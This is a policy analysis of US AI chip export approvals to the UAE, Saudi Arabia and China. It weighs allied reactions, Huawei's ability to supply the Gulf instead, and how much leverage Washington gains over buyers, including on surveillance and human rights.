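Allied governments that want to accuse Washington of a double standard have a better example in its chip sales to China than in its sales to the Gulf. On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) disclosed that BIS had approved exports of more than 879,000 AI chips to China, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to sell. The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026 and included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). The Pentagon lists both companies as having links to the Chinese military.

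BIS approved more than 879,000 AI chips for China in six months, over 12 times the 70,000 it approved for G42 and Humain in November 2025. The Gulf's chips are more powerful; the H200, which Trump announced in December 2025 that China could buy, is an older Nvidia model. But even if each Gulf chip did the work of four of those approved for China, the approvals for China would represent about three times as much computing power. However, the records mark the China licences "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

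A Dutch minister could reasonably ask why ASML should give up sales in China while Nvidia applies to sell millions of chips there. One answer is that a buyer of chips still depends on the supplier for more, while a lithography machine helps the buyer make its own chips. The two policies also come from different parts of the American government. Members of Congress wrote the MATCH Act partly out of frustration with the Commerce Department, and Mast, who leads the House committee, published the licence figures himself.

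Allied governments have to plan around American policy. Calcara and Meyers report that Europeans fear Washington will tighten or relax its export controls as part of a bargain with Beijing, which would leave Europe bound by a deal it had no say in.

### Whether allies blame the Gulf sales

The table sets the main American measures side by side.

| Date | Measure | Effect on established allies | Effect on the Gulf |
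|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Free access for some, ceilings for others | Ceilings |
| May 2025 | End of the rule; Gulf deals announced | No licence needed | Licence still needed; large sales promised |
| November 2025 | Approvals for G42 and Humain | None | Up to 35,000 chips for each company |
| December 2025 to May 2026 | Approvals of 879,000 chips for China | None directly, but reason to doubt American consistency | None directly |
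| April 2026 | MATCH Act introduced | Deadline for the Netherlands and Japan | None |
| 12–30 June 2026 | Ban on foreign access to two Anthropic models | No access | No access |
| 10 July 2026 | Upgrade of the UAE's export status | None | Licence-free chips for the Emirati government and approved companies |
| December 2026 | Congress considers adding the MATCH Act to the defence bill | Dutch campaign against it | None |

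In the reported statements on these disputes, no allied official names the Gulf sales as a grievance, and officials should have done so at some point if the sales had damaged these alliances. Calcara and Meyers identify three barriers to cooperation between the EU and the United States on AI and export controls: unpredictable American policy, disagreement over how to treat China, and Washington's neglect of its allies' interests. They do not list the Gulf sales, though a European could see the sales as an example of the third barrier.

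Allied officials may be keeping quiet about the Gulf sales out of caution. The Polish ministers who quickly objected in January 2025 took little risk, because the administration they were criticising had a week left in office. But for much of 2026 the Dutch government has publicly attacked a bill with strong support in Congress, so caution cannot fully explain why nobody mentions the sales.

The Dutch trade minister's travels suggest that the government sees the Gulf mainly as a market. When Sjoerdsma flew to Washington in December to lobby against the MATCH Act, he came directly from a trade mission in the UAE, IO+ reported.

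The July 2026 upgrade is also an unlikely cause of these disputes, because the MATCH Act, the Dutch irritation in June and the ban on foreign access to Anthropic's models all came before it. The Gulf approvals of November 2025 came early enough to have contributed, but other explanations for the distrust that followed are stronger.

Tariffs are one reason besides the chip sales for allies to distrust Washington. CSIS notes that the MATCH Act came while the United States was imposing steep tariffs on European countries, and that allies worry that resisting the act's export controls could bring more tariffs or the loss of American weapons and intelligence. CSIS also mentions recurring threats to invade a NATO ally, a reference to Trump's demands for Greenland, which belongs to Denmark. Fear for an ally's territory is a much more serious reason to distrust Washington than the sale of chips to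 Abu Dhabi.

Dutch and Japanese politicians would have to persuade their parliaments to adopt stricter export control laws at Washington's request, and CSIS judges that domestic politics in both countries currently work against this. The tariffs, the threats over Greenland and the MATCH Act's deadline would have given both countries reasons to refuse even without the Gulf sales.

### European hedging, partly with Gulf money

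Europe has begun to hedge, though its dependence on American technology limits how far it can go. In early June 2026 the European Commission proposed measures to reduce reliance on foreign technology, including a second Chips Act (Casteels, 2026, *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*). Days later, Washington cut off access to Anthropic's models, which cannot have caused the plan but strengthened the case for it. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian AI company Cohere told Axios that the approach governments were adopting was to work with American technology where they could and "build around what we can't".

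European governments are hedging against American control over their access to technology, but building alternatives will be slow. Europe has about 4% of the world's AI computing power, according to Calcara and Meyers. The EU is supporting up to five very large AI data centres as part of its drive for independence, but these will probably rely heavily on chips designed in America. For now, European governments continue to buy American technology, and they have promised to buy large quantities of American AI chips to avoid higher tariffs.

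Some Europeans see the Gulf as a partner in this effort. *Trump's AI thaw*, a November 2025 commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations, proposes that Europe and the Gulf states work together to withstand American and Chinese pressure. It points to Emirati backing for a planned 1.4 GW AI campus in France and for Colosseum, a computing centre in Italy. G42 is developing Colosseum with the Italian company iGenius, using Nvidia's Blackwell chips under European rules.

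ECFR comes close to arguing that the sales benefit European allies. It treats the easing of US export controls on the Gulf as an opportunity, because European companies returned to Gulf markets and Gulf money helped build computing capacity in Europe. It also suggests that European companies could rent computing power from data centres in the Gulf that operate under European jurisdiction.

In its commentary, ECFR acknowledges that the EU and Gulf governments have different values. The EU's AI Act restricts live biometric surveillance of the public, which Gulf governments consider essential to internal security. ECFR still recommends the act as a basis for cooperation, arguing that Gulf governments would find its approach to risk useful and gain trust abroad by adopting its transparency rules. It does not ask Washington to stop the chip sales.

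Gulf investment can also discourage allies from criticising the sales. A French government counting on Emirati money for a huge data centre has little reason to object to the UAE's privileges, even if its diplomats dislike them. The lack of complaints is therefore weaker evidence of contentment in countries that do business with the Gulf. But this does little to support the claim that the sales damage alliances, which requires allies to cooperate less with Washington. A government won over by Gulf investment has no reason to do so.

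Other US partners seem to have reacted to the Gulf deals with more envy than opposition. ECFR describes the UAE and Saudi Arabia as competing aggressively for computing power, and American analysts expect the Saudis to ask for the same export status as the UAE. In Israel, which the Diffusion Rule also put in the middle tier, The Jerusalem Post presented the UAE's upgrade as recognition of its support in the war with Iran. Neither Israel nor Saudi Arabia is an established ally, so their reactions are weak evidence of how NATO members or Japan will behave.

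### How the sales could still harm alliances

Allies may also cooperate because they have no choice. Casteels argues that the Netherlands needs American markets and components far more than the United States needs Dutch consent. He rejects the view of two researchers at Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, that ASML's monopoly gives Europe leverage. In his view, export controls are a national matter under EU law, so Washington can pressure one government at a time. If he is right, an ally could lose a great deal of trust in Washington long before it withdrew any cooperation.

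The terms of the July 2026 upgrade are a more specific reason for concern. The upgrade moved the UAE into Group A:5, where most countries belong to export-control regimes such as Wassenaar, whose members agree on which goods to restrict. The UAE belongs to none of the four main regimes, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE*. The law firm sees the change as a shift from multilateral agreements towards a bilateral relationship based on risk.

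Washington limited the risk by approving named Emirati bodies instead of the whole country. But it also showed that a government can gain some of the benefits of A:5 status through a direct deal, without joining the export control regimes. Allies such as the Netherlands and Japan prefer to agree on controls multilaterally and accept commercial losses when they enforce them. If more partners obtain similar terms, these allies will have less reason to accept those losses to maintain a shared system.

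## Whether China would supply the chips instead

Defenders of the sales answer almost every criticism by saying that China will sell chips to the Gulf if the United States refuses. Sacks argued that the Gulf deals would make American technology the global standard "before our competitors can catch up", according to CEPA. This defence works only if China can make enough competitive chips, is willing to export them and can find Gulf buyers. As of August 2026, nobody had confirmed any export of Huawei's AI chips. But Chinese companies already sell cloud services, surveillance systems and AI models in the Gulf, and a government needs few chips to spy on its critics.

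### How many chips China can make

Days before Trump's Gulf tour in May 2025, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), two researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, wrote in *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East* that Washington could drive a hard bargain because China could not yet meet its own demand for advanced chips, "let alone export at scale". In June, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips in 2025. Chinese demand exceeded a million, according to a Bloomberg story republished by Advisor Perspectives (2025).

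Huawei reportedly shipped 800,000 chips that year, according to an April 2026 report from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. Most of them contained silicon that TSMC had made before American sanctions took effect. Kessler's estimate excluded that stockpile, which helps explain the gap between the two figures. Huawei's target for 2026 is 1.6 million dies, the pieces of silicon that do a chip's calculations. Its current chips use two each, so that is enough for about 800,000 chips. The institute wants tighter controls on chipmaking machines, which gives it a reason to stress how fast China is catching up, but it still puts China's capacity at only 1–2% of the American-led industry's.

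Epoch AI has a higher estimate for 2026, of 1.5 million Huawei chips and 5.9 million Nvidia chips. Because Nvidia's chips are far more powerful, it puts Huawei's output at the equivalent of 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's at 23 million. Huawei would therefore produce less than 4% of Nvidia's computing power. CFR also arrived at 4%, after deliberately assuming that Huawei would make 2 million chips. The research firm DIGITIMES projects that all Chinese vendors together will have about 13% of the world market, but that figure appears to count chips rather than computing power.

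Memory is the main obstacle. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. SemiAnalysis calculated that Chinese factories could make tens of millions of Huawei's processor dies a year if they made nothing else on their advanced lines, but most of those dies would be of limited use without HBM. Of the 1.5 million chips in Epoch AI's estimate, half use a slower kind of memory, only 240,000 use Chinese HBM, and the rest depend on foreign HBM that Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

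Even 240,000 may be too high an estimate. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted in September that it could not keep up with demand, although it also brought forward the release of its next training chip by nine months.

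The table compares Huawei's 2026 output with what the Gulf has been promised, counting each Nvidia chip as four H100s.

| Gulf order | Size in H100s | Share of Huawei's 2026 output |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals of November 2025 (70,000 chips) | 280,000 | 32% |
| Humain's plan (600,000 chips over three years) | 800,000 a year | 91% |
| Draft UAE deal (500,000 chips a year) | 2 million a year | 227% |

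To match the US chip exports approved in 2025, Huawei would have to divert about a third of its output from Chinese customers. It could not fill the draft UAE deal even if it sent Abu Dhabi everything it made. That could change by 2030. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s that year, on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production. The draft UAE deal would then take between a ninth and a sixth of its output.

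### How the chips compare

Huawei's best current chip, the Ascend 950DT, is about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI's figures also allow a comparison with the B300, the processor in the systems Washington approved for the Gulf, though the Huawei price is an assumption.

| | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak calculations per second (4-bit numbers) | 2 quadrillion | 13.5 quadrillion |
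| Memory speed | 4 TB per second | 8 TB per second |
| Approximate price | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Calculations per second per dollar | 0.10 trillion | 0.34 trillion |
| Memory speed per dollar | 0.2 GB per second | 0.2 GB per second |

Tom's Hardware rates Huawei more highly, placing the 950PR, a version with slower memory, between the H100 and its successor, the H200. The disagreement may be due to number formats. The Huawei chip roughly matches an H100 if it works with 4-bit numbers while the H100 works with 8-bit ones, which are more precise.

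Peak speeds overstate the gap for a buyer who wants to run finished models rather than train new ones, because running them often depends on how fast memory can supply data. The two chips are level on memory speed per dollar. Huawei also makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 chips, but draws nearly four times as much power as a comparable Nvidia system. That is less of a drawback in the Gulf than almost anywhere else, because energy there is cheap.

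Training a model on Huawei's Ascend chips is harder than running one. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, so it went back to Nvidia. An Emirati company that wanted to train a leading model would probably lose years by switching to Huawei. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's best chip to go from about 7 times as fast as Huawei's to 17.5 times as fast next year.

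### What Huawei has offered abroad

In mid-2025 Huawei approached possible buyers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, according to the Bloomberg story. It offered a few thousand Ascend 910B chips, an older model. It was keeping the better 910C for Chinese firms but offered remote access to a CloudMatrix system in China that used the 910C. None of this led to a final deal. Parties in the UAE showed no interest, but one person described talks with the Saudi Data & AI Authority, a government body, as advanced.

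American officials drew opposite conclusions from these offers. Supporters of the Gulf sales wanted to move fast, before Huawei could lock in customers and later ship them more chips. Others thought that an offer of a few thousand second-best chips showed that Washington had time to insist on stronger security conditions. The supply figures support the second group for 2025 and 2026, but the first group's concern about later years is harder to dismiss.

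Huawei's next known attempt was more ambitious. Stan (2026) reported in *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* that in August 2026 the company bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government within 12 months, using 2,008 chips. At least 1,408 of them would come from the 950 series, and the whole order would have roughly the computing power of a few hundred top Nvidia processors. According to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026), the centres were for military, surveillance and other government uses.

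The State Department began to assemble a bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft to compete with Huawei in Egypt. In September, soon after President Xi Jinping visited Cairo, Egypt announced a $1 billion, 200 MW data centre with Nvidia technology (Lee, 2026, *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington*). Huawei has not necessarily lost, since Egypt could buy American chips for business and Chinese ones for its security services. Malaysia was also considering Huawei chips that month for a $494 million state project, despite a US warning (Stan, 2026, *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*).

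Huawei is therefore willing to export small numbers of chips even though Chinese firms want more than it can make. Capacity, a trade publication, describes those firms as scrambling for Huawei's Ascend chips after DeepSeek released its V4 model. Large exports would worsen their shortage. If Nvidia delivers the chips that Washington has approved for China, Huawei might have more to export.

### Whether Gulf governments would buy them

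The UAE's lack of interest in Chinese chips in 2025 is weak evidence of what it would do after an American refusal, because Washington had promised it huge numbers of Nvidia chips two months earlier. The Gulf states' response to the licence requirement of October 2023 is more informative. Their leaders "pleaded with U.S. officials to turn the taps back on", according to Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy. They are not known to have bought Huawei's Ascend chips instead, but Huawei had few to offer.

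Washington also threatens buyers. In 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" could violate American export rules. It dropped the phrase after Beijing objected, but still warns of penalties for using certain Ascend models without approval. A Gulf company waiting for Nvidia chips would risk a great deal by buying a few thousand Ascends. If Washington refused to sell to that company, the threat would weaken because the company would have much less to lose.

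The UAE and Saudi Arabia may also behave differently. The Emirati firm G42 removed its Huawei equipment to secure Microsoft's investment and has the most to lose from returning to Huawei. Saudi Arabia has kept more options open, although a state-backed AI fund there has said it would divest from China if Washington asked. In *Imports and Influence*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, Leber (2025) attributes China's influence in the Gulf to its manufacturing capacity and growing range of high technology. He concludes that American chip deals will not change how Gulf leaders see China. They accept close security cooperation with Washington for now and want closer economic ties with Beijing.

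### Where China already competes

Gulf governments have been buying other Chinese technology for years. Lee counts dozens of agreements between Chinese technology giants and Saudi or Emirati bodies since 2018, many of them for surveillance and smart cities. The Hong Kong facial-recognition company SenseTime worked on AI systems for Riyadh Season, a Saudi entertainment festival, and Alibaba's cloud business works on Saudi smart-city projects. Lee describes China's technology business in the region as "broader than it is deep". Most of the agreements' terms are secret, but the largest contract with a published value is a $206 million SenseTime joint venture from 2022, which is tiny compared with the American deals.

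China's broad presence in the Gulf is enough for some purposes. The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026) lists Chinese data centres and telecom networks in Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Qatar and Bahrain, and notes that they keep running even where Gulf AI companies have turned to American partners. A government that wants facial-recognition cameras can buy them from China whatever the US decides about Nvidia's chip sales.

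Customers can partly replace imported chips by renting Huawei systems in China through the cloud. But Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and they need it themselves. A security service might also hesitate to send intercepted calls to a data centre in another country.

AI models are the easiest to supply, since a developer can publish one for anyone to download. In September 2026 Humain released humain-m3, an Arabic model commissioned from the Chinese developer MiniMax (TradeArabia's *HUMAIN unveils frontier Arabic language model developed by MiniMax* (2026)). MiniMax built it on its own free model and trained it further on more than a trillion tokens of Arabic text, according to Liu's *Saudi firm launches LLM based on Chinese AI model* (2026) in the Chinese state-run Global Times. Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia taps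 China’s MiniMax for Arabic AI model* (2026) describes Saudi Arabia as deepening its AI ties with China while it pursues large American partnerships.

Ten months earlier, Washington had approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips to Humain. The sales may keep Huawei's processors out of Saudi data centres, but they have not kept Chinese models out of Humain. This is awkward for Sacks, who wants the world to run on the full range of American technology.

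### Whether a sale does harm if someone else would make it

"China would sell anyway" is also a moral claim, that a sale does no harm if another seller would have stepped in. This can be true for the victims, but the other seller's chips are seldom an exact replacement. If they arrive two years later, people live for two years without being surveilled, and weaker or fewer chips may not be able to do the same job. The claim excuses only the harm that the other seller would have caused.

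Even if China would supply the chips instead, the objection that Washington legitimises repression by taking part still applies. If the United States sells chips without human-rights conditions, other governments can infer that it no longer applies the human-rights code for exporters that it helped found. They could not infer this from a Chinese sale, because China never endorsed the code.

Some people would object to the United States taking part even if nobody else noticed. A getaway driver is not excused because the gang had a second driver waiting. If he were, the second driver would be excused too, and the United States and China could each excuse their own sales by pointing to the other.

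Defenders of the sales can reply that a Chinese sale would affect norms too. Huawei's engineers might bring Chinese surveillance practices with them, and Washington would have no influence over how the buyer used the system. If Huawei would otherwise win the order, this is a good reason to consider selling. But the argument depends on Washington using its influence, and none of the published conditions on the Gulf sales concerns surveillance. The objection to taking part is also stronger for some sales than for others. Supplying OpenAI's data centre hardly endorses phone-tapping, but licence-free sales to the Emirati armed forces come much closer to endorsing whatever those forces do.

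### A worked example

Suppose, using invented scores, that a shipment would cause 100 points of harm to people under surveillance, and that the United States would lose 30 points in business and goodwill by refusing it. Suppose also that selling would do 25 points of damage to norms, which refusing would avoid whether or not China supplied the chips instead. Whether refusing is the better choice then depends on how likely China is to replace the shipment.

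| Chance that China replaces the shipment | Harm to victims that a refusal prevents | Net benefit of refusing, ignoring norms | Net benefit of refusing, counting norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | +60 | +85 |
| 50% | 50 | +20 | +45 |
| 90% | 10 | −20 | +5 |

If only the victims count, refusing to sell is right as long as the chance that China would supply the chips instead is below 70%. Counting the damage to norms as well raises that threshold to 95% and changes the verdict in the last row from selling to refusing. The verdict changes only because the damage exceeds 20 points, so someone who thinks the sales do little damage to norms should still favour selling when the chance is 90%.

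The result depends heavily on two assumptions. With a 90% chance that China would supply the chips instead, refusing a sale would prevent 55 points of harm rather than 10 if Huawei's weaker chips did half as much harm as American ones. Refusing would then be right even without counting norms. But losing an order to China probably hurts Washington more than losing it to nobody. If Washington's loss doubled to 60 points whenever China stepped in, refusing at the same 90% chance would come out at −22 points even with norms included.

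The chance that China would supply the chips instead depends on what the buyer wants them for. For the full Abu Dhabi campus, it is probably below 10% over the next few years. For transcribing every phone call in the UAE, 90% is plausible. At the speed assumed earlier, transcription would need about 1,150 chips, or 2,300 if Huawei's are half as fast, and Huawei has already offered the Gulf chips in the low thousands.

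It is less clear whether China would supply enough chips to profile every resident with AI agents. The earlier estimate of 25,500 chips would rise to about 51,000 if Huawei's Ascend 950DT sustained half its peak speed. That is only about 3% of Huawei's output for 2026, but 25 times the number it offered Egypt. If the US refused to sell the chips, it would therefore have a fair chance of delaying surveillance of people the security services do not yet suspect, but it would do little to protect the dissidents they already watch.

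## Whether selling chips gives Washington leverage

Huawei cannot fill large Gulf orders for the next few years, so Washington can ask for something in return for American chips. It has already obtained investment in the United States and G42's break with some Chinese companies. It has made no public demand about how either Gulf government treats its own citizens. In July 2026 it gave up much of its power to withhold further chips from the UAE, although part of that power returns when G42's approval expires in April 2027.

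### Leverage, access, goodwill and dependence

Leverage is the ability to change another state's conduct by credibly offering or withholding something it wants. A sale can bring benefits that fall short of this. Microsoft's seat on G42's board gives the company access to G42's plans and a chance to object to them, but G42 does not have to agree. The UAE's support in the war with Iran may show goodwill towards Washington, or simply fear of Iran. That support is not evidence of leverage if the UAE would have given it without the chips. Dependence means that the buyer would suffer if supplies stopped. It gives Washington leverage only if the buyer believes that Washington might stop them and that changing its own conduct would prevent this.

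In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain how states turn dependence into power. Many global networks run through a few central hubs, and a government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). One of their examples is SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries messages between the world's banks. American officials used its records to trace terrorist funding after 2001, and in 2012 American and European pressure led it to disconnect Iranian banks.

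An export licence lets Washington demand reports on where the chips are and who uses them, and refuse the next shipment. But refusing shipments is weaker than cutting a bank off from SWIFT's messaging network, because chips already in Abu Dhabi keep working after Washington stops supplying new ones.

### When a buyer complies

A buyer that considers only its own gains and losses will comply with a demand when:

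cost of complying < chance of a cut-off × loss from a cut-off

Washington's leverage over a chip buyer depends on how much refusing a US demand would raise the chance of a cut-off, and on how much the buyer would lose if one happened. That loss excludes anything the buyer could replace from China or elsewhere.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an order is worth 100 points to the buyer and arrives in four equal batches. If the buyer refuses a demand from Washington, there is a 40% chance that Washington stops the remaining batches.

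| Point in the sale | Value of chips still to come | Chance of a cut-off | Highest cost the buyer would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first delivery | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| After one batch | 75 | 40% | 30 |
| After two batches | 50 | 40% | 20 |
| After three batches | 25 | 40% | 10 |
| After two batches, with open-ended approval for the rest | 50 | 5% | 2.5 |

Until the third batch arrives, the buyer accepts a demand that would lower its payoff by 15 points. If Washington gives open-ended approval after the second batch, the buyer refuses the same demand at once, even though half the order is still to come, because a cut-off is now less likely. Under staged licences, officials can stop supply by leaving an application unsigned, but after open-ended approval they have to write a new rule, probably over the objections of both the chipmaker and the buyer.

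Washington can regain leverage after a delivery because chips age quickly, and a buyer that wants to keep up will soon need the next generation. It can also keep some power over installed chips if an American company runs them and can shut the customer out. In the example, all 100 points would then stay at risk.

An unpredictable seller has less leverage. In June 2026 the Commerce Department cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models, for both Emiratis and Germans, regardless of what their governments had done. If a buyer expects a 30% chance of losing supply when it complies and a 40% chance when it refuses, complying reduces the risk by only 10 percentage points. Before the first delivery, that buyer would make concessions worth up to 10% of the value it places on the supply, instead of the 40% it would concede if complying guaranteed supply.

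### G42's break with Chinese companies

Washington's best-known success came before G42 received the chips. From October 2023, the UAE needed American permission to buy them. G42 then removed its Huawei equipment and sold its stakes in several Chinese technology companies, and in April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42. The US government approved advanced chips for a Microsoft-run site in the UAE that September.

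Analysts disagree about whether Washington required the break. Leber, in *Can Trump's AI diplomacy succeed, or is it doomed to fail?*, describes cutting ties with Huawei as a condition of the partnership. Chavez's brief for CSET calls the removal of the equipment and the sale of the holdings voluntary, because G42's agreement with Microsoft required neither. But Chavez also says that geopolitics influenced G42's decisions and that it took some of these steps in anticipation of the agreement, so the two accounts can be reconciled. If a company concedes because it expects to be refused otherwise, Washington has leverage even before the demand is written into a contract.

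It is less clear how much Washington gained. Leber points out that G42 sold its Chinese holdings to another Emirati state company overseen by the same member of the royal family. The sale therefore achieved almost nothing if Washington wanted the Emirati state to give up its interests in Chinese technology, though removing the Chinese hardware helped if the aim was to keep it away from American chips. American officials were not fully reassured about the hardware either. The State Department still hinted at concerns about sending G42 sensitive technology, and Just Security suggests that the company's reported ties to Huawei may explain why.

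Leber's trade figures show why chips alone are unlikely to loosen the Gulf's ties with China. The Gulf states' imports from China have nearly tripled since 2010, while imports from the United States have barely grown. Between 2020 and 2023 the UAE spent more than $730 million a year on imported semiconductors, over two-thirds of it with Chinese firms. It is not surprising that Washington got one company to replace its Huawei equipment but did not get a country to replace its Chinese phone networks, solar panels and electronics, which would cost far more.

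### The Microsoft–G42 agreement

The partnership also produced the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which Microsoft called the first of its kind. Despite its name, the agreement is a contract between Microsoft and G42, but both governments had a say in the negotiations. Microsoft took a minority stake in G42, which agreed to run its AI applications on Microsoft's Azure cloud and move key parts of its infrastructure there.

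Microsoft has said that, under the agreement, G42 would check its customers' identities to exclude Chinese ones. According to CSET, Microsoft has also considered a "vault-within-a-vault" design, which would separate advanced chips and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from the rest of the data centre, physically and in software. G42 also promised to check its business partners against the US government's lists of restricted parties, which the contract did not require.

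The agreement gives Microsoft recourse to financial penalties and London arbitration, but a company with $1.5 billion invested in its partner may be slow to punish it. Washington's own power came from the export licence for the site. War on the Rocks' *Silicon Statecraft* (2025), by the former American soldier Kody McKinley, reports that the licence restricted building access for staff from embargoed countries or blacklisted organisations.

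Because Microsoft operates the cloud, it can keep enforcing security rules after the chips arrive. McKinley notes that an operator that controls the models, data and administrators' accounts can audit or withdraw a customer's access. Microsoft has no such control over the systems that G42 runs itself.

### Reporting conditions and matching investment

The Commerce Department has not published the security and reporting conditions on its November 2025 approvals for G42 and Humain. A month before the approvals, CSET expected the licences to ban Chinese technology and staff and to require activity logs, audits and US inspection rights. According to Bloomberg's *US Considers Requiring Permits for Nvidia, AMD Global AI Chip Sales*, officials allowed some shipments to the UAE only if the recipients provided no computing services to Chinese AI companies.

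These conditions let Washington check how a buyer used its chips, which is the first of the powers that Farrell and Newman describe. But in the UAE they may cover few of G42's own chips, because only a first batch had arrived before July 2026, when G42 gained the right to buy more without a licence. The conditions still matter for Humain, which needs a licence for every purchase.

Washington's clearest use of leverage was to withhold chips until the UAE agreed to its investment terms. It announced the UAE deal in May 2025 but issued no licences under it until October. Bloomberg reports that the licences depended on the UAE investing a dollar in the United States for every dollar it invested at home. Just Security adds that the Commerce Department reportedly authorised sales only after pressing the UAE to honour its investment pledges.

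The UAE probably found this demand easy to accept. It gets assets for its money, and those assets may earn a profit. It also already invests heavily in the United States, more than $1 trillion in total according to BIS's Federal Register notice, so some of the new money might have come anyway. The demand shows that Washington can get what a rich buyer does not mind giving, which is weak evidence that it could get the buyer to change how it governs.

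The Commerce Department considered using the same method worldwide. Early in 2026 it drafted a rule under which orders of up to 1,000 GB300s would face a fairly simple review, and larger ones would need clearance before the company applied for a licence. If one company wanted more than 200,000 in one country, the host government would have to make security promises and "matching" investments in American AI, Bloomberg reported. Washington would then have negotiated with governments when they had the most to lose. By July the administration had abandoned plans for a replacement rule.

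### The promise to make G42 American

According to Just Security, the UAE has reportedly pledged to turn G42 into an American company, with Americans holding most of the shares. Days after the July rule took effect, the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering selling some shares to American investors.

If G42 kept the promise, Washington would gain a way to investigate or fine it without threatening its chip supply, because an American company's directors, bank accounts and records are within reach of American courts. Just Security also says that American ownership would give the US government more oversight.

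The benefit depends on who controls the company afterwards. Even if American investors owned most of the shares, Emirati owners could keep most of the votes, or Sheikh Tahnoon, the UAE's national security adviser, could remain chairman. The data centres would still be in Abu Dhabi, where the security services could demand access under Emirati law. BIS has not said how it will judge whether G42 has become American, so it could insist on a real transfer of control or accept a change of registration.

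### The missing demand on human rights

In the demands that have become public, US officials asked for distance from China, security against diversion, investment and, most recently, American ownership. None concerned human rights. The Microsoft agreement and the November 2025 conditions remain unpublished, so a clause on surveillance could exist, but neither government nor company has mentioned one. Saudi Arabia's release of at least 44 prisoners ended three months before Trump announced the chip deals, so it was not a result of them.

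This record does not show that such a demand would fail, because Washington may not have used its leverage. But the condition for compliance suggests that human rights would be harder to bargain over than Huawei equipment, for two reasons.

A government that believes free speech threatens its survival might see tolerating critics as a much larger loss, say 60 points, which is more than the buyer in the example would accept even before the first delivery. Meeting a narrower demand, such as letting auditors check whether a data centre processes intercepted phone calls, would be a smaller loss. To enforce a promise not to spy on citizens, Washington would also need leverage that lasts beyond delivery, because the government has to keep that promise every day after the chips arrive. G42, by contrast, could remove its Huawei equipment once, before it received any chips.

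A threat to cut off chips over human rights would also be less credible than one over China. Gulf leaders have good reason to believe that Washington would punish them for helping Chinese AI companies, since several administrations have restricted exports for that reason. They have little reason to expect a cut-off for jailing a blogger, especially after Trump criticised outsiders for lecturing the region. Chip sales give Washington leverage only on issues where the buyer believes it would act.

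Congress could make the threat more believable. War on the Rocks predicts that if partners used AI for mass surveillance or repression, members would press to cut off their access. McKinley would attach human-rights audits and acceptable-use standards to American financing and cloud credits. He also proposes "snapback" clauses, which would automatically reduce a buyer's computing allowance if Chinese vendors or other restricted parties became involved, and restore it once the buyer fixed the problem. With a similar clause for surveillance, officials would not have to decide each time whether to confront a buyer, though someone would still have to detect the breach.

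### Whether the July 2026 rule gave leverage away

Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy argue in Just Security that the July rule gave away control over computing power, potentially one of America's most valuable geopolitical assets, for very little. Washington was in a good position to ask for more, because Iranian attacks had made construction in the UAE slow and dangerous, chip approvals had stalled, and Emirati leaders were increasingly frustrated. But it granted the upgrade apparently without obtaining any new security commitment.

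In *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, a memo written for the Middle East Institute six months before the rule, Soliman (2026) argues that the United States needs more computing capacity abroad to stay ahead of China. He argues that sales to the Gulf would keep the region "anchored to the American technology stack" as it grows, and that American companies could then use Gulf data centres to serve customers in Asia and Africa.

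Ties to American technology could become leverage, according to War on the Rocks, because switching to a rival is expensive once local engineers have learned American tools and companies have built their services on American clouds. McKinley concludes that this dependence would eventually give Washington "real veto power" when a partner crosses a security line.

The two sides largely address different parts of the condition. Soliman and McKinley describe ways to increase what the buyer would lose in a cut-off, while critics of the July rule are concerned with how likely a cut-off is. Leverage depends on both, because a buyer with a lot to lose can still ignore a threat it doesn't believe.

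Soliman's argument does not require licence-free sales either. When he wrote, every purchase by G42 still needed approval, and he wanted the security conditions made public and uniform. McKinley goes further and calls American leverage "fragile" without enforceable compliance. Both could support large sales to the Gulf and still oppose ending the licence requirement.

The better defence of the July rule is that promises need to be credible too. G42 had broken with Huawei and the UAE had promised billions, yet few chips had arrived. A buyer that complies and receives nothing has little reason to comply again. Delays can also improve the buyer's bargaining position. McKinley argues that Biden-era reporting requirements made Huawei's cloud region in Riyadh more attractive, and that Gulf customers used the risk of delay to negotiate better terms, though he found no documented wave of customers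 switching.

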